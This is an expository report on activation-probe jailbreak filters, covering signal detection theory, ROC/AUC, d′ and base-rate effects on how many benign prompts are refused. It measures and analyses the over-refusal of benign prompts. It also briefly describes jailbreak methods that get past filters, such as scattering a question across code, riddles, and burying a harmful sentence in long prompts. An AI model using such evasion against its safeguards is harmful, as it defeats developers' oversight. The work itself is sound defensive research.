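# Activation-based jailbreak filters: signal detection theory, base rates and the number of benign prompts refused

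## What an activation-based filter does and how its errors are named

An activation-based jailbreak filter is a small classifier that flags prompts that look like attempts to misuse a large language model. It uses the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. The filter misses some attacks and flags some harmless prompts. Much of the vocabulary for these errors comes from radar engineers of the 1940s, who had to tell enemy objects from noise. Psychologists and doctors later adopted it, and people now use it for all kinds of classifiers.

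A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards and obtain help the developer meant it to withhold. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but training alone holds up poorly against a determined user. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded version of Claude and 4.4% of the time with Anthropic's first generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one attack that scatters the words of a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble them, and another that asks for a recipe for hydrochloric acid as a riddle about "winter's breath". Many harmful prompts involve no trick and simply ask, for example, how to break into a database. A filter ought to flag these too,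 so this report counts both plain and disguised harmful requests as attacks and all other prompts as benign.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called hidden activations. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and represents each token with 5,376 numbers at each layer, according to the model printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025). The model uses these numbers only to work out its next word, and they are ordinarily, in Anthropic's phrase, "used, then discarded". But they carry a good deal of information about the content of the text. A probe is a small classifier that turns them into a single number, the score. A higher score means that the prompt more closely resembles an attack.

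The simplest kind is the linear probe. It has one weight for each activation, plus a constant. For each token it multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the products; then it averages these sums over all the tokens in the prompt and adds the constant:

score = average over tokens of (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d) + b

Here the a's are the activations of one token, the w's are the weights, d is the number of activations and b is the constant. For example, a toy model has two activations per token, and its probe has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A prompt has three tokens, with activations (3, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 1). The weighted sums for the tokens are 5, −2 and 3, which average 2. Adding the constant gives a score of 1. The filter flags prompts that score above a threshold, so it flags this one if the threshold is 0.5.

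Developers train the weights on labelled examples so that known attacks tend to score high and known benign prompts low. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. The filter's decisions depend only on the order of the scores and where the threshold falls in that order, so the scale is arbitrary. Some developers convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1, which keeps the prompts in the same order. Others don't, and one probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) has its threshold at −5.2.

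If someone buries one harmful sentence in an enormous file of code, the average over tokens hardly moves, so the filter can miss it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a linear probe that averages this way on requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A variant that takes the highest value of a running average along the prompt missed only 1.73% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 13.55% of long benign prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average, because a long prompt gives the running average many chances to spike.

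### Why the filter is cheap

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the same text and classifies it, which takes money and time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%, and Kramár and colleagues point out that a guard as capable as the guarded model could double it. Meyoyan and Del Corro note in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* that separate models also take up memory and require work to operate. A probe avoids nearly all of this, because the guarded model has already computed the activations and the only new work is the weighted sum.

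Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimated how much computation a probe and a separate classifier each need. A probe that uses every layer of Gemma 3 27B does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it needs 2 × layers × width operations per token, where width is the number of activations at each layer. They assumed 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about 21,000 times as many. Their dimensions for Gemma were too small. With the 62 layers and width of 5,376 that Ji gives, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the ratio drops to about 12,000, so the probe's computation is still negligible in practice.

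It is less clear how much accuracy this gives up. In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the plain averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. Their running-average probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much. Later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with both set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of user chats. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe almost matched the classifier, but it flagged more benign scientific requests. So two filters that flag the same share of everyday chats can flag very different shares of benign scientific requests.

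### Flags, refusals and what the filter reads

A flag is the filter's positive decision. The operator may then refuse the prompt, pass it to a more compute-intensive classifier (escalation), or have a weaker model answer it. Readers of published figures need to know which of these happened, because the rates can differ widely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, while the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%, so the escalation rate was about 110 times the refusal rate.

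According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a flagged request to Claude Fable 5.2 now usually gets its answer from a less capable Claude model, but a request that tries to extract the model's reasoning gets no answer. Anthropic's launch announcement for the series, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that they caught some harmless requests. It describes the classifiers as separate AI systems, so they may well not be probes, but their errors have the same names and are calculated the same way. A false alarm that gives the user a weaker answer is still a loss, but a smaller one than a refusal.

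Filters also differ in how much of the conversation they cover. A prompt filter makes its decision before the model has written anything. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompt filters, as did Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the text a model processes. Some attacks look innocent at that stage. A question scattered through a computer program often becomes recognisable only once the model starts to reassemble it, and an answer full of code words may make sense only beside the prompt that defined them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore moved to a classifier that reads the prompt and the response together as the model writes. Testers found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt against it as against a pair of classifiers that checked prompt and response separately, but it used 50% more compute. Covering the response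 also changes how errors are counted, because a prompt filter makes one decision per prompt, while a filter that follows the response can raise a false alarm at any point in an exchange, and a single false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Every prompt is either an attack or benign, and the filter either flags it or lets it pass. That gives four outcomes:

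| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | attack flagged (true positive) | attack missed (false negative) |
| Benign prompt | benign flagged (false positive) | benign passed (true negative) |

Two rates summarise the table. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that are flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that are flagged. Some authors, including Kramár and colleagues, report the false negative rate instead of the TPR. This is the share of attacks missed, or 100% minus the TPR. Each rate uses only one row of the table. With an FPR of 1%, far more than 1% of flags can be mistaken, because that share also depends on how common attacks are.

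Suppose a probe has scored twenty prompts, ten of each class:

- Attacks: 91, 84, 79, 72, 66, 61, 53, 48, 39, 22
- Benign: 75, 57, 50, 42, 34, 29, 25, 18, 11, 6

The benign prompt that scored 75 might come from a student asking how a famous data breach worked. The attack that scored 22 might be a harmful request wrapped in a bedtime story. No threshold separates the two lists completely. At a threshold of 77, the filter flags three attacks and no benign prompts. At 60, it flags three more attacks but also the student's question. The table shows the results for lower thresholds.

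| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 30% | 0% |
| 60 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 45 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 80% | 30% |
| 35 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 90% | 40% |
| 20 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 100% | 70% |

Each line is an operating point, the pair of TPR and FPR that one threshold produces. The number of additional benign prompts refused per extra attack caught varies. Going from 30% to 60% of attacks caught means refusing one more benign prompt, while catching the last attack means refusing three more.

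### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) shows the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. With twenty prompts, the curve is a staircase that starts in the bottom left corner. It goes up one step each time the threshold passes an attack and right one step each time it passes a benign prompt. Here it goes up three steps before it first turns right. A perfect filter's curve would go straight to the top and then right, while the curve of a filter that scored prompts at random would roughly follow the diagonal.

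The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The square holds 10 × 10 = 100 cells, one for each pair of an attack and a benign prompt, and a cell lies under the curve exactly when the attack has the higher score. The top three attacks outscore all ten benign prompts, the next three outscore nine each, and the last four outscore eight, seven, six and three. That makes 81 of the 100 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen benign prompt. A random filter has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Signal detection theory also measures separation with d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes in standard deviations.

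AUC is useful for ranking probes but a poor guide to how many benign prompts any one of them will flag, because it covers the whole curve, including thresholds nobody would use, where the filter flags half of all benign prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider it unreliable at low false positive rates and measure the area only for rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a scale that gives more weight to the low end. One probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* has a high AUC of 0.933. At the threshold in use, it flagged 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts, but also 26% of the benign prompts from the same benchmark.

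An operator who dislikes an operating point can move the threshold, which moves the filter along its existing curve, or build a better classifier, which has a different curve. Anthropic has done both with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" within which the cybersecurity classifiers block requests that are probably benign. This is in effect a low threshold, which accepts more false positives in exchange for fewer missed attacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. A higher threshold could have achieved the same cut by letting more attacks through, but Anthropic also found that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests, which suggests that the classifier itself improved.

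Whoever sets a filter therefore needs to know how many benign prompts it will flag in order to catch a chosen share of attacks. In the example of twenty prompts, catching 80% of attacks means flagging three benign prompts in ten. At a threshold that caught 86% of short attacks, the averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 105 in every 10,000 ordinary coding prompts. It flagged 1,141 in every 10,000 hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble attacks, such as a programmer's request to check code for security holes.

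## Measuring how well the scores separate, under the textbook model

An operator who has measured a filter's error rates at one threshold can use signal detection theory to estimate them at others, if the scores follow a simple pattern. Benign scores must form a bell curve, and attack scores must form an equally wide bell curve further to the right. How well the filter can do then depends on one number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the distance between the centres of the curves relative to their width.

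Signal detection theory took shape after the Second World War. Acoustics Today (2015) recounts that the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how well people could detect weak radar and sonar signals. David Green and John Swets, then psychology graduate students at Michigan, applied the theory to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, and published the standard book on the subject in 1966. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels heavier. A probe makes the same kind of error when a benign prompt happens to score above an attack.

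The operator of a probe can see every score and calculate d′ directly, by subtracting the mean benign score from the mean attack score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Someone who has only a published TPR and FPR has to work out d′ from those two rates. Psychologists usually have to use this indirect method too, because they can't observe the quantity behind a decision, such as how loud a tone seemed to a listener, and have only the listener's yes and no answers.

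### Φ, z and the formula for d′

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The function Φ (phi) gives the share of values below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the values lie below the mean, so Φ(0) = 50%. Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. Because the curve is symmetrical, the share of values above a point x is Φ(−x).

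The function z does the reverse, turning a percentage into a number of standard deviations. So z(84%) is about 1, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. In Excel, NORM.S.INV gives z and NORM.S.DIST gives Φ.

The scale of a probe's scores is arbitrary, so it does no harm to shift and stretch it until the benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attack scores then have a mean of d′ and, by assumption, the same standard deviation. Call the threshold t. The filter flags the benign prompts that score above t, so

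FPR = Φ(−t), and therefore z(FPR) = −t

The attack curve has its centre at d′, so the threshold lies t − d′ standard deviations above that centre. The share of attacks above the threshold is

TPR = Φ(d′ − t), and therefore z(TPR) = d′ − t

Subtracting the first z from the second removes t:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

d′ is designed so that, under the model, its value is the same wherever the operator sets the threshold.

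A second number, the criterion c, records where the threshold is. The two curves cross halfway between their centres, at d′/2, and c is the distance from that crossing point to the threshold, or t − d′/2. Adding the two z values gives d′ − 2t, which is −2c, so

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The higher c is, the higher the threshold and the fewer prompts of either kind the filter flags. At c = 0, the share of attacks the filter misses equals the share of benign prompts it flags.

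*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through an example with a d′ of 2 and a threshold half a standard deviation above the mean of the lower curve. This gives a TPR of 93.32% and an FPR of 30.85%. Both measures can be calculated from these rates, since z(93.32%) is 1.5 and z(30.85%) is −0.5. The difference between the two z-scores is d′, which is 2. Minus half their sum is c, which is −0.5, so the threshold lies half a standard deviation to the left of where the curves cross.

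### When a rate is 0% or 100%

The formulas can't be used when a filter flags none of the benign prompts in a test or all of the attacks, because z(0%) is minus infinity and z(100%) is plus infinity. This happens easily in small tests. The most common remedy adjusts only the extreme rates, but Stanislaw and Todorov note that the loglinear correction may work better. It adds 0.5 to the number of flagged prompts in each class and 1 to the total number of prompts in that class before calculating the rates. Its advocates recommend it even when neither rate is extreme.

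The twenty prompts used earlier to draw the ROC curve need this correction, since one threshold flagged no benign prompts and another flagged every attack. At a threshold of 77, three of ten attacks become 3.5 of 11 and zero of ten benign prompts become 0.5 of 11. The results for all five thresholds are:

| Threshold | Corrected TPR | Corrected FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 31.8% | 4.5% | 1.22 | 1.08 |
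| 60 | 59.1% | 13.6% | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| 45 | 77.3% | 31.8% | 1.22 | −0.14 |
| 35 | 86.4% | 40.9% | 1.33 | −0.43 |
| 20 | 95.5% | 68.2% | 1.22 | −1.08 |

The criterion moves by more than two standard deviations from top to bottom, while d′ hardly changes. Real scores may not show this pattern, because d′ changes with the threshold if the two curves have different widths. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful of the two assumptions.

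The correction matters for good filters because, when a probe flags no benign prompts, its d′ depends largely on how many benign prompts the tester used. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and flags none of 100 benign prompts. The corrected FPR is 0.5/101, or about 0.5%, and d′ is about 3.9. If it flags none of 10,000 benign prompts, the corrected FPR is 0.005% and d′ is about 5.2. The same probe could produce both results, so d′ values based on zero false positives are comparable only if the tests used about the same number of benign prompts.

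### The ROC curve and AUC from d′

Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the whole ROC curve:

TPR = Φ(d′ + z(FPR))

One measured operating point is enough to work out d′, and d′ is enough to draw the curve. The same formula turned round gives the FPR that an operator must accept in order to catch a chosen share of attacks:

FPR = Φ(z(TPR) − d′)

The AUC also follows from d′. It is the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign prompt, so take one of each and subtract the benign score from the attack score. The difference between two independent values from bell curves follows a bell curve too. Its mean is d′. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two original variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The attack has the higher score whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

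AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Comparing the twenty prompts' scores pair by pair, without assuming bell curves, gives an AUC of 0.81. Under the textbook model, that AUC corresponds to a d′ of 1.24, close to the values in the table above.

### How much separation a filter needs

The table below uses the FPR formula to show what share of benign prompts a filter must flag to catch 90%, 95% or 99% of attacks. For example, with a d′ of 3 and a target of 95%, z(95%) is 1.64. Subtracting 3 gives −1.36, and Φ(−1.36) is about 8.8%, which is the share of benign prompts flagged.

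| d′ | AUC | FPR to catch 90% | FPR to catch 95% | FPR to catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.33% | 0.93% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.38% |

A filter with an AUC of 0.921 has to flag more than a third of benign prompts to catch 95% of attacks, even though that AUC looks respectable. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 adds only 0.015 to the AUC but cuts the FPR at that detection rate from 8.8% to 0.93%. Raising it to 5 adds about 0.002 to the AUC and cuts the FPR by a further factor of more than 20. To two decimal places, the filters with a d′ of 4 and 5 both have an AUC of 1.00. Anyone choosing between good probes on AUC alone would need three or four decimal places and a test large enough to estimate them reliably.

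Catching the last few attacks also means flagging many more benign prompts. With a d′ of 3, raising the share of attacks caught from 90% to 99% raises the FPR from 4.3% to 25%. The filter then flags about 21 more of every hundred benign prompts to catch nine more of every hundred attacks.

Some operators start instead with a limit on false positives. If the filter may flag only 0.1% of benign prompts, the model predicts that it will catch 14% of attacks with a d′ of 2, 46% with a d′ of 3, 82% with a d′ of 4 and 97% with a d′ of 5. Catching 95% of attacks within that limit requires a d′ of 1.64 + 3.09, or about 4.7, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.9996.

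The smallest percentages are the least reliable. An FPR of 0.01% requires a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the benign mean, and a handful of unusual benign prompts that far out would make the real rate several times higher than predicted.

### Why d′ and the criterion need separate measures

A filter with a d′ of 3 and its threshold where the two curves cross misses 6.7% of attacks and flags 6.7% of benign prompts. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. If retraining increases d′ to 4, a threshold at the new crossing point lowers both to 2.3%. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the only way to catch more signals with fewer false alarms is to reduce the overlap between the curves. A developer can do that by moving the means apart or by reducing the spread of scores within each class.

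Overall accuracy mixes how well someone can tell two things apart with how readily they say yes. Wixted gives an example from memory research in which two people say whether they have seen a face before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memory for the faces is equally good. But with equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, because the second is much readier to say yes, with a criterion of −1 instead of 0.

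A model that discriminates better can still have lower accuracy. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four language models to predict whether they would refuse a request and then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a d′ of 3.29, well above GPT-5.2's 2.40, but its predictions were right only 80.0% of the time, against 88.9% for GPT-5.2. Llama had a criterion of −0.86 and predicted refusal far too often. On requests that it almost always answered, its predictions were right only 68.7% of the time. A stricter threshold for predicting refusal could remove many of these errors, even if the model got no better at telling requests it would refuse from requests it would answer.

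A change in criterion and a loss of sensitivity need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in criterion, and measures that correct it would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. The same applies when a filter starts flagging more benign prompts. Moving the threshold will restore the old hit and false-alarm rates if d′ is unchanged, but if d′ has fallen, no threshold will restore both, and the probe needs retraining or replacing.

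A criterion of zero is a reference point and often a poor setting for a filter. With a d′ of 4, it flags 2.3% of benign prompts, and an operator who can accept only 0.1% has to raise c to about 1.1. The right threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. In signal detection theory, it corresponds to a ratio between the heights of the two curves at that point.

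Both measures also depend on which prompts the tester used. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of how language models decide whether to act, that a criterion calculated from labelled examples is relative to the mix of examples in that benchmark, so criteria from different benchmarks aren't comparable. The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested had a TPR of 86%. It flagged 1.05% of ordinary coding prompts, which gives a d′ of 3.4 and a criterion of 0.6. It flagged 11.41% of the hard negatives, which gives a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion close to zero. The threshold was the same in both cases, but the hard negatives score higher than ordinary prompts, so the benign curve is closer to the attack curve and the crossing point is closer to the threshold. A d′ is therefore of little use to someone setting a filter without a description of the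 benign prompts behind it.

### System prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same split to models' refusals. Operators often try to make a model safer by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions they give it before the user's message. The new prompt may well lead the model to refuse more harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth asked whether such changes make a model better at telling harmful requests from safe ones or just readier to refuse.

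They wrote system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family came in three degrees of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with instructions for doubtful cases. With three wordings of each, that made 72 prompts. They tested 13 models while keeping the users' requests the same. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look dangerous. To save money, they gave the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

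Here a refusal counted as a flag, so refusing an unsafe request was a true positive and refusing a safe one was a false positive. The formulas for d′, c and the correction were the ones given above. Among the ten models with the full set of requests, d′ varied widely, from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ overall, 4.08, but this was based on so few requests that its lead over Gemma is weak evidence of a real difference.

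The system prompts mostly changed the criterion. It averaged 0.553 under the prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under those that favoured refusing, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. The choice of prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′. Average d′ was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under the evidence prompts, but most other differences in d′ between families were too small to distinguish from chance.

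Clearer instructions had a still more one-sided effect:

| Clarity of the system prompt | Mean d′ | Mean c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit, with instructions for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The differences in d′ weren't statistically significant, while all the differences in c were. A model with the average d′ and c for vague prompts would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the averages for the most detailed prompts, it would refuse about 80% and 5.8%. Most of the five-point increase for unsafe requests comes from a greater tendency to refuse any request, but someone who looked only at those requests might think the detailed prompt had made the model better at telling them from safe ones.

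The finding about the criterion held up when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted the analysis to the ten models with the full set of requests, and again when they used the same 28 requests for all 13 models. The absolute values of d′ are less reliable, because they changed with the choice of requests and depend on what counts as a refusal. An automated judge, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the responses into six types, and only outright refusals counted. A model that turned down a harmful request but offered a safe alternative was therefore counted as having missed it. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses, and most of the disagreements concerned these offers. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated their ROC curves and AUCs from the formulas and the average d′ and did not vary a threshold, so the results aren't evidence that scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

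The study measured what models did, and a probe on the same model could separate the requests better or worse than the model's behavior does. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared linear probes with models' own answers on whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. Training the models to be assistants lowered the d′ of their answers by 0.34 on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, the probes were at or near perfect in every model. Several models without assistant training answered poorly on that task, and assistant training corrected this. Information can therefore be present in the activations without reaching the answer, so a d′ for refusals is a poor substitute for measuring the probe itself.

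System prompts may still matter to someone running a probe. A model's activations on one token can depend on all the tokens before it, so an earlier system prompt can change the activations on the user's message. If a new system prompt raised attack and benign scores by the same amount, d′ would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would flag more of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results can't show whether this happens. An operator can check by scoring the same labelled prompts under the old and new system prompts and comparing d′ and c at the same threshold.

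## Turning error rates into refused prompts: the base rate

An FPR of 1% can mean a handful of mistaken refusals or hundreds of thousands, depending on how many benign prompts a service receives. The number of attacks blocked likewise depends on how many attacks the service receives, which is usually far fewer. Converting error rates into counts therefore requires a third number, the base rate (π), which is the share of all prompts that are attacks.

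### Precision and benign prompts flagged per attack caught

Out of N prompts, πN are attacks and (1 − π)N are benign. The filter flags a share TPR of the attacks and a share FPR of the benign prompts. Precision is the share of all these flags that fall on attacks. N cancels, which leaves

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability round. The TPR is the chance of a flag given an attack, while precision is the chance of an attack given a flag. For someone worried about refusals, the ratio of the two terms in the denominator is easier to use:

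benign prompts flagged per attack caught = (1 − π) × FPR / (π × TPR)

Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. That makes 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 benign prompts. The operator sets the threshold to catch 90% of the attacks, or 900 a day. The textbook model gives the FPR for each d′, and the rest is multiplication:

| d′ | FPR | Benign prompts flagged per day | Per attack caught | Precision |
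|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.29% | 429,000 | 477 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.33% | 32,800 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 1.1 | 47% |

Of every 100 prompts that the filter with a d′ of 4 flags, 97 are benign, even though its AUC is 0.998 and it lets through more than 99.6% of benign prompts. Halving its FPR would raise its precision from 2.7% to 5.2%, whereas catching all 1,000 attacks at the current FPR would raise it only to 3.0%.

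Letting some attacks through reduces false flags far more, because it allows a higher threshold. With the same d′ of 4, a filter set to catch half of the attacks would flag only about 320 benign prompts a day. Catching 400 more attacks would add roughly 32,500 false flags, or 81 for each additional attack caught.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time on this service. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) calls accuracy "completely irrelevant" for detecting attacks on networks, because most of the figure comes from harmless traffic that the system correctly ignores.

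Precision measured on a test set can mislead just as badly, because testers usually include far more attacks than a real service would see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that read an AI agent's action record for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that mixed normal examples with attacks or anomalies, between 16% and 86% of the examples were attacks or anomalies. The paper also calculates that one of its own detectors, with an AUC of 0.879, would have a precision of 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. With the same TPR and FPR, its precision would be about 80% on a test set in which half the examples were attacks.

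The FPR in the formula must also be the rate on the service's own traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of the users' prompts. For a service with 10 million benign prompts a day, the curated test would predict 500,000 false flags a day, when the actual number would be nearly two million.

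### The separation needed for half of all flags to be attacks

Precision reaches 50% when the filter flags one benign prompt for each attack it catches. Setting the ratio to 1 gives the highest FPR that allows this, π × TPR / (1 − π), and d′ follows from the formula z(TPR) − z(FPR). For a filter that catches 90% of attacks:

| Base rate | Highest FPR | d′ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 0.91% | 3.6 |
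| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.09% | 4.4 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.009% | 5.0 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.0009% | 5.6 |

Each time attacks become ten times rarer, the permitted FPR falls tenfold, but the required d′ rises by only 0.5 to 0.8. The rise is this small only because the model assumes a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and the model is least reliable in the tails.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

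Computer security had this problem long before language models. Intrusion detection systems monitor a network and raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the usefulness of these systems depends mainly on how rarely they raise false alarms, and much less on how many intrusions they catch. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

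The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick. Most people guess that the patient is probably ill.

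Axelsson illustrated the base rate of intrusions by imagining a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers produce a million log entries a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten entries, so 20 entries in a million, or 0.002%, contain traces of one. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

Even if the system catches every intrusion, an FPR of one in 100,000 gives a precision of only about 66%. With a more realistic TPR of 70%, precision is 58%. Axelsson then treated each block of ten entries as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. An FPR of one in 1,000 then produces about 100 false alarms a day, alongside at most two real ones. One officer could perhaps get through that many, but precision is about 2%, and Axelsson predicted that people would no longer care when the alarm went off.

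Axelsson concluded that a useful intrusion detector needs an FPR below one in 100,000 events. In the textbook model, a detector needs a d′ of 4.8 to achieve that while catching 70% of intrusions. A few of the detectors with published results at the time came close, but several had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, roughly one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would have been real.

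The argument depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of power station and paper mill operators. These suggested that most operators would distrust an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. The traffic figures were also assumptions, which Axelsson called subjective, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to make a detector with an FPR of 1% usable.

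Erbacher repeated the exercise with figures for a large network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks send data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about twelve an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on duty at all times.

### What carries over to prompts

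The formula doesn't depend on what the filter examines, so for prompts too, the FPR largely determines precision when attacks are rare. Axelsson wanted a precision above one half because a security officer loses patience when most alarms are false, but an automatic filter keeps refusing at the same rate however many of its flags are wrong. Its mistakes affect the users whose benign prompts it refuses, and for them the FPR matters more than precision. An operator might reasonably accept a filter that refuses one benign prompt in 300, even if nearly all of its refusals are mistakes.

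Precision becomes important again when a flag leads to something more serious than a refusal, such as a person reading the conversation or the account being suspended. In the example with a d′ of 4, the filter flags about 33,700 prompts a day. At Erbacher's rate of twelve an hour, reading them all would take about 350 analysts working eight hours each. One approach from intrusion detection is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long an operator should wait before acting on an alarm about a user, given that few users are hackers. Waiting could work for suspending accounts but not for refusing prompts, because the model has to answer or decline straight away.

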